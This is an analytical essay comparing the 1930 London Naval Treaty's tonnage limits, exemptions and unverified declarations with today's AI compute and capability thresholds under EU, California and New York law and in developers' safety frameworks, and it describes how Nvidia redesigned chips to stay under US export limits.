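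The critics have a precedent in the 1920s. According to Pen and Sword's description of its book *Warships After London*, France and Japan used the unlimited cruiser and submarine classes to make up for their inferiority in battleships. Hall considers the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns almost entirely a product of the Washington limits. Navies that had built cruisers to take advantage of the Washington rules might well do the same with torpedo boats under the London treaty.

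### What American officials and senators said in 1930

Two US Senate committees examined the treaty in May 1930. The Foreign Relations Committee, which was formally responsible for it, was friendly. According to Time's *Treaty Talk*, the Naval Affairs Committee under Senator Hale of Maine was hostile and had no official role. Hale's committee heard 25 witnesses, almost all admirals. Nineteen officers thought the new ratio with Japan unsatisfactory, while three officers and the navy secretary, Charles Adams, supported it.

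The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarizes the testimony under headings for the main points in dispute, including parity with Britain, the choice between 6-inch and 8-inch guns for cruisers, Japan's share of each category, and the clause that let a navy exceed its quota. No heading deals with exempt vessels, but the summary reduces about 600 printed pages to 46, so it may omit testimony on the subject.

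The treaty's opponents were looking for faults, but they said little about whether Article 8 favored Japan. The New Zealand Herald's *London Naval Treaty* (1930) quotes a long minority report by three senators, which called the agreement "a billion dollar treaty for the purchase of naval inferiority". Andrade's 1966 doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes the reservations that senators proposed before the treaty passed by 58 votes to 9. They concerned the ratio with Japan, heavy cruisers, the right to exceed quotas, and whether the United States should commit itself to building its full allowance.

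The officials who defended the treaty gave a general reason for leaving things out, though they did not discuss exempt ships in the abstract either. Adams said that combatant strength seemed to be the only possible basis for comparing navies, and argued that governments would never agree if they also counted merchant ships, bases, fuel and population. In testimony reported by a newspaper in the online archive Papers Past, Henry Stimson, the chief American delegate, accepted that merchant ships affected combat strength but thought it would have been impossible to include them in the treaty.

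Admiral Pratt, the delegation's naval adviser, distinguished naval strength "in the broad", which he thought nobody could measure accurately, from "fleet combat strength", which he considered definite and measurable. This is a good argument for exempting tankers and slow sloops but a poor one for exempting torpedo boats, since a 30-knot boat with four torpedo tubes contributes to fleet combat strength and is as easy to measure as a destroyer. Pratt's own interest in gunboats that could screen battleships is also hard to reconcile with this argument.

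Ten officers rejected combatant strength as the only measure of parity. Rear Admiral Standley argued that a war might end without a battle between fleets, and that a navy needed additional ships to patrol its trade routes. By his reasoning, a sloop escorting merchant ships was part of naval strength. Rear Admiral Reeves added that a 6-inch shell struck as hard from a merchant ship as from a cruiser, so an armed merchant ship could sink an unprotected cruiser. If so, a gunboat like *Erie* could too. But these officers wanted more freedom to choose ships within each quota, and did not ask for the treaty to count more kinds of ship.

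### How much exempt tonnage the navies built

The estimate below covers surface combatants that each navy laid down from 1931 to 1936 and treated, or could have treated, as exempt under clause (a) or (b). It excludes auxiliaries and special vessels such as the minelayer *Okinoshima*. For each navy, the estimate is the number of ships multiplied by their standard displacement, with the total divided by the navy's quotas.

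The Chidori boats count at 600 tons each, the legal limit. The Ōtori boats count at their actual 840 tons, although at that weight they were legally destroyers. The British figures are based on seventeen sloops averaging 1,050 tons, about fourteen minesweepers of roughly 815 tons and five Kingfishers. The British counts and the allowance for small Japanese minesweepers, minelayers and submarine chasers are approximate.

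| Exempt tonnage laid down, 1931–36 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Torpedo boats | 0 | 0 | 9,120 |
| Sloops and gunboats | 4,000 | 17,850 | 0 |
| Minesweepers and other small craft | 0 | about 14,000 | about 5,500 |
| Total | 4,000 | about 31,900 | about 14,600 |
| Share of destroyer quota | 2.7% | 21% | 14% |
| Share of both cruiser quotas together | 1.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
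| Share of destroyer and cruiser quotas together | 0.8% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

Britain built the most exempt tonnage by a wide margin, but this does little to support the critics. None of its exempt ships had torpedoes, and most of the sloops had a top speed of only about 16 knots. Britain had also been building sloops before the treaty, and if the treaty had counted them, Britain would presumably have asked for a larger quota. Exempting a familiar type of ship need not upset a balance when governments agree the exemption and the quotas together; the risk arises when a navy responds to the exemption by building a new type of ship.

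The American admirals also worried about more than tonnage. Adams put the difference between the 6-inch and 8-inch cruiser plans at 30,000 tons, close to the whole British total in the table. The admirals argued at length about this difference because those ships could fight other cruisers.

Britain and the United States also had little need for extra tonnage outside their quotas. Hall finds that for the treaty's first four years they kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines almost exactly at earlier levels, well below the permitted maximum. Both governments thought the next conference might lower the limits, so they saw little point in building up to them.

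American planners wanted to fill their quotas. In October 1930 the General Board argued that the balance between the powers would fail unless each navy built its specified tonnage. The Board's programme for 1932 to 1936, which Andrade reproduces, lists carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines but no gunboats. Congress refused to pay for a navy of treaty strength, and Andrade calls the treaty's allowance an opportunity the country did not take. The Americans therefore had unfilled quotas and did not need the gunboats *Erie* and *Charleston* to get around them.

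Japan had a stronger motive. Hall describes it as the only power at or near the limits in cruisers, destroyers and submarines alike. According to figures in the Senate abstract, Japan had about 129,400 tons of destroyers less than 16 years old, built or under construction, in May 1930, compared with a quota of 105,500 tons for the end of 1936.

The United States was even further above its quota, with 226,313 tons against 150,000, but most of its destroyers dated from the war. The treaty let a navy replace destroyers laid down before 1921 after 12 years, and later ones after 16. The Americans could therefore replace most of their destroyers by 1936 if Congress provided the money. Japan had newer destroyers that it could not replace for years, so it had less room for new designs within its quota.

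*Chidori Class Torpedo Boat* (Rickard, 2018) describes the class as built to fit just under the lower size limit for destroyers. The critics are therefore right about both the motive for these boats and their intended fighting value, but their argument about the effect is weaker. The twelve Japanese torpedo boats add up to 8.6 per cent of the destroyer quota, but Japan had none in service until November 1933, and from then until the autumn of 1936 it had at most the four Chidori boats. At 600 tons each, those four come to 2.3 per cent, and after *Tomozuru* capsized they had only half their original torpedo tubes. The effect would have been larger if the design had worked, since Japan had planned twenty of these boats.

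The table leaves out auxiliaries because they were not combatants, but some of them had more military potential than any torpedo boat. The submarine tender *Taigei*, which Japan laid down in 1933, displaced about 10,000 tons, more than all twelve torpedo boats together. The Japanese navy converted it into the aircraft carrier *Ryūhō* in 1942. The ship had no flight deck while the quotas were in force, so it did not affect the balance of 1936. In the long run, though, clause (c) probably exempted a more valuable ship than any exempted under clause (a).

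### False figures and the lack of inspection

Hall concludes that the naval treaties had very little effect on the strength of the Japanese fleet after Japan's first reductions in battleships. He attributes this to building programmes in 1931 and 1934 that scheduled many ships for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired, and to heavy cruisers that weighed much more than Japan declared. Small exempt ships are not part of his explanation.

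Japan had less need of exemptions because it was willing to lie about the size of its cruisers. It had laid down the eight Nachi and Atago cruisers in the 1920s and declared them at 10,000 tons each, but Hall reports that each displaced about 3,000 tons more. The undeclared total of about 24,000 tons was 22 per cent of Japan's heavy-cruiser quota and more than all the Japanese exempt tonnage in the table.

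The treaty relied on each government's own figures, and no foreign inspector measured the ships. The measurement itself would not have been difficult. A ship sinks deeper as it gets heavier, and the weight that sinks it by one inch depends on the area of the hull at the waterline. Since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton, and an inch is a twelfth of a foot:

tons per inch = waterline area in square feet ÷ 420

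In rounded dimensions, a cruiser of this type was 630 feet long and 60 feet wide at the waterline, and its hull filled 70 per cent of that rectangle. The waterline area was therefore 26,460 square feet, so each additional 63 tons would lower the ship by one inch in the water. If the cruiser was 3,000 tons over its declared weight, an inspector who knew how much fuel was aboard would have found it floating about four feet deeper than that weight implied.

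Inspections could therefore have caught the largest false declarations, but they would have done less about exempt ships unless the treaty had also required governments to report them. When Japan declared a cruiser at 10,000 tons, other governments could question the figure and perhaps disprove it, but Japan did not have to give them any figure for a torpedo boat that it considered exempt. The best-supported criticism of the exemptions is that they removed these ships from the exchange of information as well as from the quotas, although the treaty could have required governments to report the ships without limiting them.

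### What the powers changed in 1936

The naval powers met again in London in December 1935, and Japan left after a few weeks. According to a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, every naval power represented there except Britain and the United States refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. The treaty of March 1936 therefore had no tonnage quotas. The United States, France, Britain and several other members of the British Commonwealth signed it, but Japan and Italy did not.

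The new treaty still limited the size and guns of individual ships, and it greatly extended the exchange of information. It classed a 600-ton torpedo boat as a "light surface vessel" of sub-category (c), the same class as an ordinary destroyer. Navies could build any number of vessels in this class, which covered ships of up to 3,000 tons with guns no larger than 6.1 inches.

The 1930 treaty had not required governments to report a 600-ton boat, but the later treaty did. Under the treaty text at NavWeaps, a government had to include each such boat in a yearly building programme and send the other signatories fifteen particulars, including its displacement, dimensions, engine power, designed speed, guns and torpedo tubes. It then had to wait at least four months after both steps before laying the keel. If it made an important change to the design during that time, the four months started again.

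Governments did not have to give advance notice of sloops and auxiliaries, but each had to send the others a full list of its minor war vessels and auxiliary vessels, with the same particulars and the service each ship was meant for, and update it every January. Britain had proposed a similar yearly list of auxiliaries in 1930. A sloop completed in February might not appear on the new list until the following January. But a navy that wanted to add torpedo tubes to a finished sloop had to give four months' notice, because the change would make the sloop a light surface vessel.

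The one gap in the lists was "small craft", naval surface vessels of 100 tons or less, which governments did not have to report even if they carried torpedoes. The size limit for building a torpedo boat in secret had fallen from 600 tons to 100.

While the powers tightened the rules for torpedo boats, they relaxed most of those for auxiliaries.

| | Auxiliary under clause (c), 1930 | Auxiliary vessel, 1936 |
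|---|---|---|
| Largest gun | 6.1 inches | 6.1 inches |
| Guns above 3 inches | four | eight |
| Torpedoes | forbidden | forbidden |
| Design speed | 20 knots | 28 knots |
| Armour plate | forbidden | forbidden |
| Equipment for laying mines | forbidden | no rule |
| Aircraft | no landing equipment; at most three at sea if the ship could launch them | not designed or adapted primarily to operate them at sea |
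| Catapults | one on the centre line; unclear for a pair on the sides | two |

The official print at the National Library of New Zealand also gives the figures as eight guns and 28 knots. An unarmed tanker designed for 22 knots had failed the 1930 speed test, but under these rules it was an ordinary auxiliary.

The changes suggest that the signatories, after a little over five years of seeing the exemptions in use, were more worried about unreported torpedo boats than about armed transports or sloops. Governments now had to list their sloops and auxiliaries every year, but among the previously exempt ships, only torpedo boats required advance notice. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because relaxing the tests had little downside once there were no quotas to protect. Japan, which had used the exemption most deliberately, for its torpedo boats, was also no longer part of the negotiations.

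The 1936 treaty dropped the four-gun rule, which suited a new kind of British sloop. *Bittern*, completed in 1938, and the later Black Swan class carried six 4-inch guns, had no torpedoes and were slower than 20 knots. They qualified as minor war vessels under the 1936 treaty, but would have counted as destroyers under the 1930 treaty because clause (b) allowed no more than four guns above 3 inches.

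The 1930 rule set a limit of four guns, so these sloops, which had six guns in three twin mounts, exceeded it. Knowledge's *London Naval Treaty*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, wrongly paraphrases the rule as a limit of four gun mounts, which the sloops would have met.

British sloops thus benefited from the change, though this does not show that Britain asked for it with them in mind. The change gained Britain less than it would have in 1930. If the four-gun rule had survived, the sloops would have been light surface vessels, but Britain could still have built as many as it wanted by announcing each one four months before laying the keel.

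## Compute and capability thresholds in AI rules

A naval architect could estimate a ship's weight from its length, beam and draught. For AI models, the European Union, California and New York use training compute, the total number of operations performed to train a model, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the other two, and under its rules the developer can dispute the result. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, also set themselves capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

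### Calculating training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the computer adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so:

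training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers as one way of estimating their position. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

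That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of this size reaches the European threshold after training on 4.1 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to reach California's.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a training compute of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Counting all 1 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both.

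The guidelines also allow a developer to calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days.

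The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly where a model will fall relative to it before training begins, because the developer has to plan for the chips needed for training in advance.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports, so a company that reports 0.9 × 10^25 could in good faith have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. That leaves more room for disagreement than the naval powers had over what "ready for sea" meant. The margin does not affect Llama 3.1 405B, because even the bottom of its range, 2.7 × 10^25, is well above the European threshold.

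### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. The lower tier covers models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough guide is that a model belongs in this tier if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions, since a model that meets both conditions is left out if it does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually versatile model can be included without meeting them.

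The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although a recent amendment postponed other parts of the Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

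Under the version of the law current on 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute figure is not part of this definition, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

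A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may argue in the same notification that the model does not belong in the upper tier, but bears the burden of proof under the guidelines. Supporting evidence could include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training.

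The Commission will not accept the argument that a developer has made a dangerous model safe with filters or other safeguards. In its view, the risk is still there and the developer still has to manage it. The developer's duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end on the day it notifies the developer of its decision.

Under the guidelines, the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" is also expected to rise over time. A developer whose model has just passed 10^25 should therefore have a better argument in 2026 than in 2023, when models of that size were close to the best available. The limits in the 1930 treaty did not change in this way.

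Under *Article 52* of the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

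Designation can cover a highly capable model even if its developer trained it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the compute threshold. Under the naval treaty, no power could similarly classify another country's 595-ton boat as a destroyer because of its torpedoes.

### What counts towards the European total

Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, with some exceptions. They do not count compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that taught the researchers something but left no trace in the model, or for training a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a smaller one (distillation).

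The parent's work in writing training text for the smaller model does count, unless that text is publicly available. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, of which a parent with 1 trillion parameters wrote 2 trillion. Writing text takes only the two operations per parameter that make a prediction:

- training the small model: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24
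- writing the text: 2 × 1 trillion × 2 trillion = 4.0 × 10^24
- total: 1.03 × 10^25

The small model is just over the threshold. If the text generated by the parent model had been public, only the first figure would count, and the small model would be well under the threshold. The compute used to train the parent doesn't count in either case, although training it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the total.

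Anyone can download an openly released model and train it further, and it would be absurd to treat every such person as the developer of a frontier model. The Commission's guidelines therefore suggest that a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the company responsible for a model on the EU market.) For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Further training of the whole model takes the same compute per token as the original training, so the modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

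If the original model is in the upper tier, the modified one is too, and whoever modified it must notify the Commission. The Commission says that few modifications are currently that large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Oddly, the one-third rule can set a lower threshold for modifiers when the original compute is unknown. A modifier who does not know that figure and cannot estimate it has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier. If Meta had kept its figures secret, a company adapting Llama might have become responsible for it at about a quarter of the level that applies now.

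Two identical models just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold can be treated differently depending on who did the last part of the training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, the Commission's guidelines count both amounts as training of the same model, which then crosses the threshold. If a different company does the same extra training, it adds only 22 per cent to the original compute, less than the one-third that would normally make it a provider. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

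The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps a model in the laboratory may therefore have no duties for it, however powerful it is. However, the guidelines treat some models used internally as being on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service that the company sells.

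Specialised models are also exempt. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to simulate physical systems. By the same reasoning, a model built only to design proteins would probably be exempt, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

Openly released models in the lower tier are exempt from some of the paperwork, provided the developer does not charge for them or restrict them to non-commercial use. Llama 3.1 405B is too large to qualify. Because Meta released it before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

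These interpretations bind no one except the Commission, which has said it will follow them when enforcing the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes these as broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) and other material changes to the model.

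The threshold is a definition, not a presumption, so a developer cannot escape it by showing that its model is harmless, and an official cannot extend it to a dangerous model that falls below it. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need another law.

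The second tier depends on revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", with annual revenue of more than $500 million including its affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A new company with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could therefore train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still be subject only to the lighter requirements.

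New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test.

The two measures cover different companies. Under the Commission's assumptions about the H100, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Almost any company that crossed the compute threshold, including a new one with no sales, would also have crossed the old spending threshold.

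The original law also covered distillation, according to an analysis on the legal website JD Supra. It applied to a smaller model trained from a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million, and the analysis reports that California's law had no such provision. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the amended definition has the same threshold as California's and likewise counts later training and fine-tuning.

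The New York law does not cover companies that only use or host someone else's model, or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). European rules differ for large modifications. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama 3.1 405B would pass the EU's one-third mark and take on upper-tier duties. It would have no duties in California or New York, because even the combined total of 5.8 × 10^25 is below their threshold.

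| | European Union | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | more than 10^25 FLOP | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | presumption, which the developer can contest | model is a frontier model | model is a frontier model |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | none | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million |
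| Can officials add a model below the line? | yes, by designation | no | no |
| Who can change the threshold | the Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | the state legislature | the state legislature |
| Start of these duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Changing the thresholds

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51 directs it to do so by delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators. The Act cites more efficient training methods and better hardware as reasons for a change.

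The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25. An internal Commission note from the start of the year had listed reviewing the threshold as a priority but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relayed a report by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

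If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer fall under the presumption, which would be sensible because newer models have overtaken this 2024 model. But the Commission would depend more on designation to cover capable models trained with less compute, and to designate them it would have to use the criteria it had set aside.

California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and it should prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify.

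The preference for outside verification addresses a weakness that the naval treaty never fixed. It is also a reason to keep a compute or revenue threshold rather than move to capability tests. Revenue is easiest to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. Compute is harder, because outsiders can see a data centre but not how much of its computing time went into one model.

New York amended the definitions in its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A state legislature can therefore loosen or tighten a rule quickly. The naval powers needed a new conference to revise their limits, and the revised limits came into use only after the old treaty had expired.

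### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, established by testing, at which a developer must add safeguards. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a relative threshold, since it compares a model with the best models of its time. The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are absolute and describe particular kinds of harm.

California's law combines compute and capability thresholds. It uses compute and revenue to define which companies are large frontier developers, and it requires them to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers set these capability thresholds themselves, and the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

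The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. Models at either level must have adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, because they could do damage while still inside the company.

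In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws in software. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

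Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers more skilled users and novel weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

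These decisions show why a capability threshold can track danger more closely than a compute threshold. Compute is a single number, so it cannot show that a model is more dangerous in the hands of a hacker than a biologist, or that it could help with a known weapon but not a new one. A developer that knows which risks its model poses can focus on the right safeguards. A capability threshold would also apply to a small model that learned a dangerous skill from a larger one, regardless of how much compute its training used.

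### The difficulty of measuring ability

A developer can forecast a model's abilities from smaller models, but can test the model itself only after at least some of the training. By then the developer has spent most of the money, and any dangerous ability already exists.

The result also depends on the testers' effort. A model that fails at a task with a simple instruction may succeed with better instructions, more time, suitable software or further training. A failure may therefore only mean that the testers did not find the right method, whereas one success shows that the model can do the task. This makes it much easier to establish that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not.

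Chance adds to the problem. Suppose a model can complete a certain cyberattack in 3 per cent of attempts. The probability that it fails all of twenty test runs is:

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

More than half the time, the testers would see no successes. But an attacker who could make a hundred independent attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The testers could run more trials, but a realistic attack may take hours or days to set up, and some of the worst outcomes cannot be tested safely.

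Researchers have to use substitute tests to measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They may ask the model questions about laboratory work, or compare how well volunteers do a similar but harmless task with and without its help. Someone must then judge whether the results amount to "significant" help with a real weapon. Two competent teams could disagree about the same scores, which is much less likely with a count of guns or parameters.

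Developers who are unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold sometimes treat it as if it has. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the safeguards meant for a more dangerous class of model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This is prudent, but a published classification can then reflect either a demonstrated ability or a failure to rule one out.

In both companies' frameworks, the developer judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Outside testers may contribute, but the company decides what evidence is enough, and a finding that the model has crossed a threshold can delay a product or make it more expensive to run. OpenAI's decision on Astra is some evidence that a developer will put its own model in the highest class, but it isn't evidence of how developers classify models that they have tested less thoroughly or placed just below a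 threshold.

A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Anthropic replaced its whole policy in February 2026. California law allows this but requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

European law allows a stronger check. According to the guidelines, the Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can also require changes or withdraw the model from the market. No signatory of the 1930 treaty could board another navy's ship to check its displacement. The Commission would face the same measurement difficulties as the developer, but it would have no commercial interest in the result.

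## Staying below AI thresholds and staying below naval limits

Japan designed torpedo boats to weigh less than 600 tons so that they would not count against its destroyer quota. Some critics of compute thresholds expect AI developers to do the same by training models with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In the closest documented case, Nvidia redesigned chips used to train AI models to fit an American export limit. The parallel with warships is an analogy, not a finding by the AI researchers cited.

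### Nvidia's A800 and H800

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2022), a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

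The US export rule covered Nvidia's A100, which could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. For Chinese customers Nvidia made the A800, which had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second, according to the technology news site Verdict. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews (2022), that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second claim mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes a second. Article 8 of the London Naval Treaty had a similar safeguard, denying its exemption to ships "designed or fitted" to launch torpedoes.

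Nvidia later did the same with a faster chip, the H100, and called the result the H800. The H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia did not have to reduce that speed, because slowing the connection was enough to avoid needing a licence.

A chip fell outside the American rule if it was below either limit, so Nvidia could reduce whichever figure mattered less to its customers. Under clause (b) of Article 8, by contrast, a sloop had to meet all four conditions to be exempt, and a single torpedo tube disqualified it. If the American rule had covered any chip that reached even one limit, the A800 would have needed a licence for its processing performance alone.

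The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis judged that the redesigned chips performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the chips' designers had acted legally.

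In October 2023 the agency dropped the transfer rate and kept the 4,800 limit, which both chips exceeded. It also added a measure called performance density, which is the performance score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Without this, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The limits for data-centre chips going to China were:

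| Performance score | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | obtain a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | obtain a licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | notify the government first |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | notify the government first |
| anything else | | nothing under this rule |

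Under the revised rule, a hypothetical chip that scored 1,600 on 250 square millimetres had a density of 6.4 and needed a licence. If the designer spread the same performance over 400 square millimetres, the density fell to 4.0 and the exporter only had to give notice. To escape the rule entirely, the chip needed more than 500 square millimetres, twice the original area, which made it more expensive to manufacture. However, a chip scoring 1,599 was exempt at any density.

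Nvidia also designed chips to fit the new limits. The trade site TweakTown names three of them, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's published specifications list 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368. That is about 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, closer than most of the torpedo boats were to their limit.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" to enable AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). The Economist's *Picking losers* pointed out that her department had needed a full year to deal with Nvidia's previous workaround, the A800. Nvidia had announced that chip openly, so the department knew about it during the delay.

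### No documented case for a model

No developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training to stay below a legal threshold. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise the possibility in *Beyond FLOPs* but give no example. They worry that a developer might stop training at the threshold and release a model that is more error-prone and biased than it would have been with more training.

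That harm seems avoidable, because a developer with a budget of 10^25 operations can choose a smaller model and train it on more data. Within that budget, the developer can train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on almost 17 trillion tokens, about four times as many as it could use for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The designers of the Chidori class had a harder problem, since their navy had specified the weapons as well as the weight.

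Developers can also get more ability out of a given amount of counted compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of other models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, and using more compute when the model answers questions. Developers could use these techniques to avoid a threshold, but they also have ordinary commercial reasons to use all of them.

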